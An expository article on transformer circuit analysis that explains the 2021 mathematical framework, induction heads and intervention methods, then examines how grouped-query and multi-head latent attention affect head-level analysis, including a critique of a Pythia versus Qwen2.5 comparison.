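# Circuit analysis in modern transformers: what survives of the original framework

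## What does the circuits framework claim, and what kind of model was it written for?

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by tracing it to particular parts of the network and the connections between them. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse engineer trained networks, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. A transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token.

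In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) established much of the vocabulary that researchers still use for transformers. They claimed that a transformer has far more linear structure than its usual description suggests, so one can multiply out its layers and rewrite the model as a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit. They developed the framework for models with at most two layers, which had attention but no MLPs, and expected it to stay "at least partially relevant" for larger models.

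### The residual stream and the sum over heads

A transformer keeps one vector for each token. An embedding matrix $W_E$ supplies its starting value, each layer adds something to it, and an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final vector into logits. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. It has $d_{\text{model}}$ dimensions.

In a standard layer, attention comes first. Each of several attention heads computes, for every token, a weighted mixture of information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) then handles each token's vector on its own: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result (these entries are the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the outcome to the stream. With $h$ for a head and $m$ for the MLP:

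$$x^{\text{mid}} = x + \sum_h h(x), \qquad x^{\text{next}} = x^{\text{mid}} + m(x^{\text{mid}})$$

Every component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a vector. Nothing else happens to the stream between layers. So if one layer writes through a matrix $W_O^1$ and a later one reads through $W_I^2$, the product $W_I^2 W_O^1$ describes how far the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. The same linearity means that the stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get the same outputs. (The stream is also much narrower than all the neurons and heads that share it, which is why they preferred to study virtual weights and not the stream itself.)

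The sum over heads in the first equation needs a short justification, since engineers usually write an attention layer differently. They stack the heads' result vectors $r^1, r^2, \ldots$ into one long vector and multiply it by one big output matrix. Cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product falls apart:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & W_O^{2} & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

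The decomposition into heads is exact, but a single head may not be a sensible unit of explanation. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes transformers trained on artificial sequences generated by several independent hidden factors, each with its own orthogonal part of the residual stream. The task constrained only the combined contribution of the heads. Some heads specialised in one factor, some split a factor with other heads, and some mixed several factors. Which of these happened depended on the process that generated the data, the number of heads and the course of training. The decomposition holds in all these cases, but the individual heads match the computation one wants to understand in only some of them.

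### One head as two matrices

Take a single head. It has four matrices: query $W_Q$, key $W_K$, value $W_V$ and output $W_O$. The first three map the stream down to a smaller space of size $d_{\text{head}}$ (often 64 or 128), and $W_O$ maps back up. Suppose for now that the head has already computed its attention pattern $A$, a table whose entry $A_{ij}$ gives the weight that destination token $i$ places on source token $j$. The head then computes a value vector for every source, mixes the values according to the pattern, and maps the mixture back to the stream:

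$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

Substituting each step into the next gives $h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$. Since $A$ acts only across positions, and $W_O W_V$ only on each token's vector, Elhage and colleagues write the head as a tensor product, which is notation for "apply one matrix along each side of the table $x$":

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$$

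The pattern comes from the queries and keys. The score between destination $i$ and source $j$ is the dot product of $W_Q x_i$ and $W_K x_j$, which is $x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j$. A softmax turns the scores for each destination into positive weights that sum to one, and a mask excludes later tokens. (Real models also divide the scores by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, a constant.)

A head's four weight matrices matter only in two pairs. $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$ is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ is the OV circuit, which determines what information moves and in what form it arrives. Both are $d_{\text{model}}$ by $d_{\text{model}}$ matrices of rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$. The merged matrices are too large to run a model with efficiently, but they are easier to reason about.

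The softmax is the only nonlinear step in a head, and it is entirely in the QK circuit. Elhage and colleagues use this in a thought experiment where they run the model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model without MLPs, and ignoring normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

### Path expansion in a one-layer model

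Now put heads between an embedding and an unembedding, with no MLP. The whole model is a product of three terms, and multiplying it out gives a sum:

$$T = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E) = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$$

This is called path expansion, and each term is one route from input token to output logit. The direct route, $W_U W_E$, moves nothing between positions, so it can only express which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term goes through one head. Including the embeddings turns the head's OV circuit and its QK circuit, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, into tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table shows which source tokens a given destination token attends to, and the OV table shows which next tokens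 each source makes more likely when attended to.

Elhage and colleagues call the resulting patterns skip-trigrams, which consist of a source token, a gap, the current token and the next token. When they searched the tables for large entries, they found mostly copying, where attending to a token raises the probability of that same token. In one model, a summary statistic based on the eigenvalues of the OV table classified 10 of 12 heads as copying heads. Positive eigenvalues roughly mean that groups of tokens raise their own logits. They call the statistic strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it copies.

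The expansion also explains a class of errors. A head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the QK table links "keep" to "in" and "at", the OV table links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", and nothing links all three tokens at once. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that such errors were common. I think this is one of the better arguments for the framework, since the errors follow from the factorisation and would look arbitrary without it. The drawback of the expansion is its size. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV table has about 2.5 billion entries. The paper compares understanding the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head.

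### Composition and induction heads

With a second layer, a head reads a stream to which earlier heads have already written, and this can happen at any of its three inputs. In Q-composition an earlier head's output feeds the later head's query, in K-composition its key, and in V-composition its value. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information into one: the pair behaves like a single "virtual attention head" with pattern $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ and OV matrix $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$. To gauge K-composition between two heads from the weights alone, Elhage and colleagues compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors:

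$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2} \rVert_F\, \lVert W_{OV}^{h_1} \rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The paper subtracts the value that random matrices of the same shape would give. Its first plot of these scores showed K-composition and almost nothing else, which a later correction traced to a bug in the paper's linear algebra library. The corrected plot still shows the main K-composition result, but it also shows more composition than the original text describes.

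The standard example of two composed heads is the induction head. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", where an induction head raises the probability of "sat". An earlier head, the previous-token head, attends from each token to the one before it, so at the position of "sat" it writes into the stream that the preceding token was "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, is now at the second "cat". Its query encodes "cat", and its key at "sat" encodes "preceded by cat". These match, so it attends to "sat", and its OV circuit copies "sat" into the prediction. Formally, the score between destination $i$ and source $j$ gains a term

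$$x_i^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

which is large when token $i$ and token $j-1$ are the same. No one-layer model can do this, because the key has to contain something that an earlier head put there. As a test, Elhage and colleagues gave their model random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary statistics about which word follows which are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places.

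This recipe is the simplest, but there are others. Two of the induction heads in the corrected plot also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. In models that add position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, heads can pass positions to later heads, which use them to locate tokens. This makes a second algorithm possible.

The evidence for larger models is different. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found that MLPs made weight analysis much more complicated, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. They studied 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. They hypothesised that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the text before them grows. They rate their evidence for this as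 strong and causal in small attention-only models, but medium and only correlational in large ones. Other groups have since reproduced the finding that induction heads exist.

### Testing a circuit by intervention

Weights show what a component could do. To learn what a model's output actually depends on, researchers interfere with a running model.

Ablation removes a component's output and measures how much the model's performance drops. The simplest version sets the output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this noisy when they mapped a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. Their task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They replaced each removed output with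 its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They also showed that small changes in method sharply change a circuit's faithfulness score (how much of the full model's performance it reproduces), so the score reflects the researchers' choices as well as the circuit. When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the name to the output, backup heads that are normally idle in this task took over part of the job, so ablation understated how much the removed heads had mattered.

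Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one recorded from a run on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves, say, one MLP's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites that MLP's output with the saved one, and measures how far the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, repeating this for every MLP locates the ones that handle the landmark and ignores those that handle English grammar. Patching from a clean run into a corrupted one ("denoising") tests whether a component suffices to restore the behaviour, while patching from a corrupted run into a clean one ("noising") tests whether the behaviour needs it. If the output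 requires both A and B, denoising either alone has no effect, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising either alone has no effect. A finer variant, path patching, changes the signal only along the route from one component to another, so it can separate a direct influence from one that passes through a third component.

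### What the 2021 analysis left out

Elhage and colleagues acknowledged how much they had simplified. Their largest omission is the MLP, which they left out of most of the analysis, partly to isolate what is new about attention and partly because they had had "much less success" with it. MLPs hold two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and many attention heads interact with them, so they estimated that less than one third of the parameters could be understood without considering MLPs. In a one-layer model with fixed attention patterns, the input to each MLP neuron is a linear function of the tokens, so path expansion still works up to the neuron's nonlinear function.

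They regarded two other omissions as superficial. Biases, the constant vectors that layers add, can go into the weights if one gives the stream an extra dimension that always equals one. Layer normalisation takes more work. Each time a layer reads from the stream, a real transformer first rescales what it reads:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\, D\,(x - \bar{x}) + b$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma(x)$ their standard deviation, $D$ a learned diagonal matrix and $b$ a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map, and $D$ and $b$ are also fixed, so all three can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Only the scalar $1/\sigma(x)$ depends on the input. Because a scalar commutes with every matrix, they treat it as a variable weight on all the paths that pass through that point. They note that this makes it harder to compare the importance of paths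 that run through different layers.

The toy models of 2021 had at most two layers, a context of 2,048 tokens, and dense attention, meaning that each token can attend to every earlier one. Unusually, they added sinusoidal position signals just before computing queries and keys, so no position information entered the residual stream. Rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, shares that property. In this respect the toy models are closer to later models than GPT-2 is.

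### The models then and since

GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues found their circuit, is the best-known testing ground for these methods. The table compares it with the 2021 toy models and two later designs. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of models in eight sizes, all built to the same plan for research on interpretability and training. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes its model as a modification of Meta's Llama design, built for fast and efficient use.

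| Model | Size | Keys and values | Position and reach of attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models of 2021 | 0–2 layers, usually 12 heads and width 768 | one set per head | sinusoidal signal added before queries and keys; dense | none |
| GPT-2 small | 12 layers, 12 heads | one set per head | position embedding added to the stream at the input; dense | after attention |
| Pythia (70M to 12B) | 6–36 layers, 8–40 heads, width 512–5,120 | one set per head | rotary; dense | in parallel with attention |
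| Mistral 7B | 32 layers, 32 heads, width 4,096 | 8 sets for 32 query heads | sliding window of 4,096 tokens | 14,336 hidden units |

Mistral 7B uses grouped-query attention, in which four query heads share each set of keys and values, and its tokens can't attend directly to anything more than 4,096 positions back. In Pythia, the MLP in each layer reads the same input as the attention heads, so it can't use their output from that layer. Biderman and colleagues used this parallel layout at every model size for consistency, although the usual advice was against it below 6 billion parameters, and were surprised to find no loss of performance.

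In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that modern models such as Llama 3 and Qwen typically use rotary embeddings, and that many have gated MLPs such as SwiGLU, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from its input. Yet the equations they set out for the field are still close to GPT-2's. These equations add a position vector at the input, follow attention with an ungated MLP, and omit normalisation. The survey mentions rotary embeddings in a remark after the first equation, and gating and normalisation in footnotes.

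## What remains of a separate attention head when heads share keys and values?

Designers let several heads share keys and values, as in Mistral 7B, to make text generation faster. A model generates one token at a time, and each new token attends to the earlier ones. The software stores the earlier tokens' keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, argued that loading this cache from memory limits the speed of generation more than the arithmetic does. He proposed multi-query attention, in which each head has its own query and output matrices but all the heads of a layer share a single key matrix and a single value matrix. With eight heads, the cache shrinks to an eighth of its size. In his translation model, the decoder's time per token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds.

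Shazeer's experiments also give a first idea of what a head loses by sharing. He trained language models with 192 million parameters, widening the MLPs to make up for any parameters removed from the attention layers. Eight ordinary heads reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 29.9, eight heads sharing one set of keys and values reached 30.2, and a single ordinary head reached 31.2. So separate queries and outputs alone recovered about three quarters of the gap between one head and eight.

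Multi-query attention can make training unstable, and it lowers quality somewhat. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) proposes a compromise, grouped-query attention, which divides a layer's query heads into KV groups. The heads in each group share one key matrix and one value matrix. With one group this is multi-query attention, and with as many groups as heads it is the ordinary multi-head attention of GPT-2. *PeekKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, reports that most open-weight models now use grouped-query attention, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen.

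### The layer is still a sum over heads

Write $g(h)$ for the group that contains head $h$. The head takes its query and output matrices from its own weights, and its key and value matrices from the group. Its score for destination $i$ and source $j$, and its contribution to the stream, are

$$s^h_{ij} = x_i^T (W_Q^h)^T W_K^{g(h)} x_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O^h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, W_V^{g(h)} x_j$$

Cutting the layer's output matrix into blocks, one per query head, works exactly as before, so the whole layer is

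$$\text{Attn}(x) = \sum_h \big(A^h \otimes W_O^h W_V^{g(h)}\big)\cdot x$$

Each query head still has a QK circuit, $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^T W_K^{g(h)}$, and an OV circuit, $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^{g(h)}$. Both have rank at most $d_{\text{head}}$, as in the original 2021 framework. Path expansion also still works, because it doesn't require two heads to have different value matrices. The analysis of a single head is therefore unchanged.

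The change is in how heads relate to each other. Take two heads $h$ and $h'$ in the same group. Their OV circuits are $W_O^h W_V^g$ and $W_O^{h'} W_V^g$, with the same right-hand factor. That factor determines which directions of the source token the values can pick up, so both heads read the same subspace. The same holds for the keys. The heads differ in where they look, through $W_Q^h$, and in where they write, through $W_O^h$. (There is a little more freedom than this suggests. $W_O^h$ can ignore some of the value's entries, so two heads may in practice use different parts of what the group reads. But neither can use anything outside it.)

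Sharing also limits how much information a group of heads can move from one token. If two heads in the group attend to the same source token $j$, together they add $(A^h_{ij} W_O^h + A^{h'}_{ij} W_O^{h'})\,v_j$ to the residual stream, where $v_j$ is the group's one value vector for that token. However many heads in the group attend to the token, they move the same $d_{\text{head}}$ numbers, while two heads with separate values could move twice as many.

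One can compare the output matrices of heads in a KV group column by column, because the heads share value vectors. In ordinary attention, the individual entries of two heads' value vectors don't correspond, since one can multiply a head's value matrix by any invertible matrix and its output matrix by the inverse without changing the model.

### A worked example

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) confirms that all dense Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention. For the 1.5B model, the Hugging Face configuration file of a model listed as based on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives a hidden size of 1,536, 12 attention heads and 2 key-value heads. Each head therefore has dimension $1{,}536 / 12 = 128$, and each group of six query heads shares one key-value head.

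With one value matrix per head, the layer's values could together read all $12 \times 128 = 1{,}536$ dimensions of the residual stream. With two groups, they read at most $2 \times 128 = 256$. Two source tokens that differ only in the other 1,280 dimensions produce identical values, so the values that heads in that layer move can't distinguish them. The keys read up to 256 dimensions as well, which may overlap with those the values read. Queries can still read from the whole residual stream, and outputs can still write to all of it, because each of the twelve heads keeps its own query and output matrices.

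This limit applies to each layer separately. The model has 28 layers, each with its own two value matrices, and an MLP can rewrite information into directions that a later layer can use. The limit therefore restricts which layer can move what, but it does not permanently hide any part of the stream from attention. The proportions are similar in the other Qwen2.5 models. A configuration file for a derivative of the 0.5B model, also on Hugging Face, gives 14 query heads and 2 groups, and *Reviser* (2026) lists 28 query heads and 4 groups for the 7B model.

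| Model | Width | Query heads | KV groups | Heads per group | Dimensions that the values of one layer read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 14 | 2 | 7 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 256 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 28 | 4 | 7 | 512 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 8 | 4 | 1,024 |

### Composition into a group

Composition, one head's output serving as a later head's input, splits along the same line. Let an earlier head $p$ write to the stream through $W_O^p$, and let $h$ be a later head in group $g$. What the later head picks up depends on one of three products:

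$$\underbrace{W_Q^h W_O^p}_{\text{Q-composition}} \qquad \underbrace{W_K^g W_O^p}_{\text{K-composition}} \qquad \underbrace{W_V^g W_O^p}_{\text{V-composition}}$$

Only the first depends on $h$. K- and V-composition go into the group as a whole.

An induction head, for example, needs a key that encodes "preceded by cat", and that information comes from an earlier previous-token head. In a grouped layer, if one head's key contains this information, so do the keys of every other head in the group. A head in the group that does a different job needs queries that don't respond to that part of the key. A second induction head in the group needs only a suitable query and output, because the key is already there. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, everything the six heads in a group match on must also fit into the same 128 key dimensions.

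Sharing also affects how composition is measured. Elhage and colleagues' composition score multiplies the earlier head's OV matrix by the later head's QK matrix, which includes $W_Q^h$, so two heads in one group can have different K-composition scores even though the group picks up the same thing from the earlier head. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead measures how much the subspace that the earlier head writes to overlaps with the subspace that the later head's key matrix reads from, on a scale from 0 to $d_{\text{head}}$. In a two-layer attention-only model, this measure picked out the link from previous-token heads to the top induction head more clearly than the older score did. The paper also applies it to Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which has 14 query heads and 2 KV groups, by repeating the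 shared key and value weights for every head. Since the measure for keys involves no query matrix, all seven heads of a group must get the same score, and a diagram of the strongest K- or V-connections in such a model can show one connection as seven lines.

### Which unit should an experimenter remove?

An experimenter who wants to ablate or patch "a head" in a grouped layer has to decide what that means.

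| What the experimenter changes | What follows in the layer |
|---|---|
| One head's query | That head's attention pattern changes |
| One head's output | That head's term in the sum changes |
| A group's key for one token | The attention patterns of every head in the group change |
| A group's value for one token | Every head in the group moves something different from that token |

Software can hide the fact that heads share keys and values. Much analysis code expects each head to have its own key and value matrices, so libraries "ungroup" the heads by copying the group's matrices once for every query head. Ordinary model code copies the key and value vectors in a similar way. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) describes a small Spanish-language model with 8 query heads and 2 KV groups, whose code computes two sets of keys and values and repeats each four times before the attention step. Copying doesn't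 change the model's output, but an intervention has different effects before and after the copy. Zeroing the values before the copy removes the whole group's output, while zeroing one head's copy removes only that head's output, just as zeroing the output directly would. Patching one head's copy of a key gives two heads in the same group different keys for the same token, which no input could do.

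Researchers differ on whether to knock out a single query head or the whole group that shares keys and values. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information* (2026) zeros the output of one query head, which removes its term from the sum "without touching any other head". *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026), which studies errors from cache compression, knocks out whole groups. In its models with 16 query heads and 4 KV heads, one knockout replaces the outputs of four query heads, 512 numbers in all. With a single KV head, one knockout replaces the outputs of all 16 query heads, which is everything the attention layer has gathered for that position. The group is the natural unit for cache compression because the software can free a stored key and value only when no head in the group needs them.

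Patching either a single head or a whole group can mislead circuit analysis. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how language models solve small logic problems, found that patching a single head in Mistral 7B might show little effect because other heads in its group, which may do a similar job, outweigh it. The study therefore also patched all four heads of each group together. It added heads 25 and 26 of layer 9, which share a group, to its circuit based on the group results, the heads' weakly positive individual scores and their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues met the same problem with backup heads in GPT-2 small, but when heads are grouped there is an added reason to expect the backup in the same group. Group patching has the opposite weakness because it also removes any heads in the group that have unrelated jobs, and their loss counts towards the measured effect.

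Individual query heads can evidently still specialise in unrelated jobs when they share keys and values. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scored each of the 208 query heads in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with grouped-query attention. The strongest induction head, head 0 of layer 15, scored 0.94. Three more induction heads, each in a different layer, were among the fifteen heads that stood out most on the paper's own measure. It is sensible to run both experiments and say which unit each number refers to. This matters most when comparing models, because "one head" may mean one term of the sum in one model and seven in another.

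### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek's models share in another way. In multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeek-V2, a layer first compresses each token's stream vector into one shared latent vector, and each head then builds its own keys and values from that:

$$c_j = \text{RMSNorm}(W_D\, x_j), \qquad v^h_j = W_{UV}^h\, c_j, \qquad k^h_j = \big[\,W_{UK}^h\, c_j\,;\; \text{RoPE}(W_{KR}^h\, x_j)\,\big]$$

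RMSNorm is a variant of layer normalisation that rescales a vector without subtracting the mean. The semicolon joins two pieces of the key into one longer vector. The second piece, which encodes position, comes directly from the residual stream rather than through the latent.

Multiplying out gives each head an OV circuit of the form

$$W_{OV}^h = W_O^h\, W_{UV}^h\, D\, W_D$$

where $D$ is RMSNorm's learned diagonal matrix, together with one scalar per source token from the rescaling. So the 2021 decomposition survives here too, with the same kind of variable scalar that layer normalisation already required. Every head in the layer shares the right-hand factor $W_D$, but each has its own $W_{UV}^h$. Compared with grouped-query attention, the heads draw from one larger common pool, and each can choose its own part of it. The attention score becomes a sum of a content term, which goes through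 the latent, and a positional term, which doesn't.

*QK-Normed MLA* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a layer as wide as DeepSeek-V3's, with a latent of 512 dimensions and, for each head, 128 content dimensions and 64 positional ones. It also shows how the software avoids rebuilding old keys by multiplying the current query by $(W_{UK}^h)^T$ and comparing the result directly with the stored latents. This is the same regrouping of matrices that merges $W_Q$ and $W_K$ into a QK circuit, but here it is done for speed.

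The only circuit study of this design so far seems to be *Through the Bottleneck*, by S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026). They trained a 114-million-parameter model with 24 layers, 8 heads per layer, a 512-dimensional stream and a 128-dimensional latent, first on web text, code and mathematics and then on simple children's stories. To see what the latent retains, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a vector. At layer 12, a probe on the latent recognised whether a token named a character with 95.5% accuracy, as well as a probe on the whole stream did. When the probes had to identify the exact token, accuracy dropped from 96.5% on the stream to 73.4% on the latent.

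A linear probe for position, with 16 possible answers, was 21.7% accurate on the latent and 37.2% accurate on the stream. S and colleagues call 21.7% near chance and conclude that the latent discards position. But chance is 6.25%, so the latent evidently keeps some information about position. The probe also recovers little about position from the stream itself, so the test is weak evidence of what the bottleneck removed.

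S and colleagues also found that all five heads they classified as induction heads were in layer 12. Their explanation is that computing keys and values from one latent makes it efficient for induction heads to gather in one layer. The composition argument above supports this, because once $W_D$ lets the previous-token signal through, every head in the layer can use it. But the evidence is thin. The five heads had induction scores of 0.19 to 0.25, which is weak for induction heads. S and colleagues had only one training run and no ordinary-attention model for comparison, and they say both gaps prevent them from attributing the pattern to latent attention.

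### Venkatesh's comparison of Pythia and Qwen2.5

If heads in a group read the same keys and values, circuits might be concentrated in fewer places. Venkatesh (2026) makes the strongest version of this claim in *Architecture, Not Scale*, arguing that attention type predicts how concentrated a circuit is better than model size does, and that grouped-query attention makes large models easier to study.

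He compared, on three tasks, three Pythia models (160M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters), which have separate keys and values for every head, with the three Qwen2.5 models in the first table above. For IOI, he used 500 sentences per model and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong names. For induction, he built 200 sequences of random tokens in which one token recurs, and measured how well the model predicted the token that had followed it the first time. For factual recall, he wrote 493 prompts with one-token answers, such as one asking for the capital of France, and tested each model on the prompts it answered correctly and on those that all three models in its family answered correctly.

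In each case he ranked the heads and removed them in order from the top until performance had dropped by 80%. He measured concentration by the number of heads removed.

| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts its family shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
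| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M could not do the induction task, so it had no induction circuit to test. On IOI, removing the top Qwen head cut the logit difference by 90% in the 7B model and reversed its sign in the two smaller ones, so they preferred the wrong name. Removing a random head from a middle layer did not hurt performance. Venkatesh also found that the top head stayed the same across the two sets of facts in every Qwen model. In Pythia-1.4B it moved from layer 12 to layer 23, and in Pythia-6.9B from layer 4 to layer 16. He concludes that monitoring tools built on circuits would be more dependable in models with shared keys and values.

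### Does sharing explain the difference?

The counts in that table measure different things in the two families. Venkatesh writes that ablating one KV head in Qwen disrupts every query head that shares it, so one removal disables six or seven query heads, compared with one in Pythia. On IOI the Qwen models therefore lost 7, 6 and 7 query heads, against Pythia's 5, 2 and 3. By this count Pythia's circuits are smaller. A single query head within the Qwen group may be responsible for the whole effect, but an experiment that removes the whole group can't show that.

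The induction counts are harder to convert. Venkatesh's five most important IOI heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to one KV group, and the lists for the other two Qwen models have the same form. So his ranking can include the same group several times as different heads. In the 1.5B model, the six removals in the induction task silenced 6 query heads if they all fell in one group, and 36 if they fell in six different groups. Pythia-1.4B's figure of 22 is between the two.

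Some concentration also follows from how the components are counted. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 56 KV groups, and Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads. Removing Pythia's heads in bundles of eight would lower its counts too, without any change in the model.

Another reason for doubt is that the decisive group of heads is in layer 0 for both IOI and factual recall, in both the 1.5B and 7B models. Judging by the head numbers that Venkatesh reports, it is the same group in both tasks (heads 6 to 11 in the 1.5B model, heads 0 to 6 in the 7B model). Every later layer depends on the output of layer 0, so removing half or a quarter of its attention heads may simply give the rest of the network inputs that never occurred in training. Venkatesh appears to have set values to zero, which makes this problem worse. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average for this reason.

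His control, in which removing heads elsewhere does no harm, shows that the model depends heavily on layer 0, but not whether that dependence is specific to names or facts. The reversed sign on IOI is some evidence that it is, since a model that was merely confused should have no preference between the two names, and two of the heads that detect repeated names in GPT-2 small are also in layer 0. But "The capital of France is" contains no repeated name, and the same group is decisive there. Measuring how much the model's predictions on ordinary text deteriorate when that group is removed would settle much of this. If they deteriorate severely, the circuit's stability across easy and hard facts is what one would expect of any component that all the model's predictions depend on, and monitoring it would provide little information.

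The induction task offers a partial contrast, because Venkatesh ranked heads there by how strongly they attended to the right token. A layer-0 group that everything depends on would not rank first unless it also had the induction pattern. This is also the task on which the two larger Qwen models needed six removals.

Venkatesh's account of factual recall is inconsistent in a way that affects his main claim. He states that all three Qwen models break after exactly one removal, but a few sentences later he states that the 0.5B model requires eight. His table gives one. He describes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, based partly on the drop from eight removals to one. If the table is right, the count doesn't change and only the location moves, from layer 4 to layer 0. Three model sizes are also few for establishing a phase transition.

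The other contradiction is about what was removed to produce the accuracy losses of 36.4%, 97.2% and 92.8% that he reports for layer 0. According to the table's caption, it was all the layer's attention heads, but according to the text, it was a single KV head. For the 7B model, this is the difference between removing 28 query heads and removing 7.

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026), which uses the same two families to compare methods of compressing weights, lists further differences. Pythia runs attention and MLP in parallel and applies rotary positions to only part of each query and key, while Qwen2.5 has sequential blocks, gated MLPs, RMSNorm and a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens. The block layout alone could matter for layer 0, because the first MLP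 receives the first attention layer's output only in Qwen. The factual prompts were plain sentences for Pythia and used a question-and-answer format for Qwen. Each family also had its own set of shared facts, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen.

Giving each head its own keys and values doesn't always spread a circuit across many heads. In Venkatesh's table, removing 4 of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads breaks its recall of facts it otherwise gets right, and removing 2 heads from Pythia-1.4B breaks its performance on indirect object identification.

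*Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025), a study of models that take images as well as text, also claims that sharing "greatly simplifies the analysis of attention heads", but gives a different reason, that there are fewer keys and values to inspect. A layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of its models, does have only 4 sets of keys and values for 28 query heads, but it still has 28 QK circuits and 28 OV circuits.

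### What a matched experiment would look like

Venkatesh himself writes that isolating the effect of sharing would require matched models trained with and without it. The direct way is to train several pairs of models that differ only in the number of KV groups, using the same data in the same order and more than one random seed. Sharing removes parameters, so the experimenter must either accept a smaller attention layer or widen the MLPs, as Shazeer did. Widening the MLPs keeps the total parameter count equal but changes a second component.

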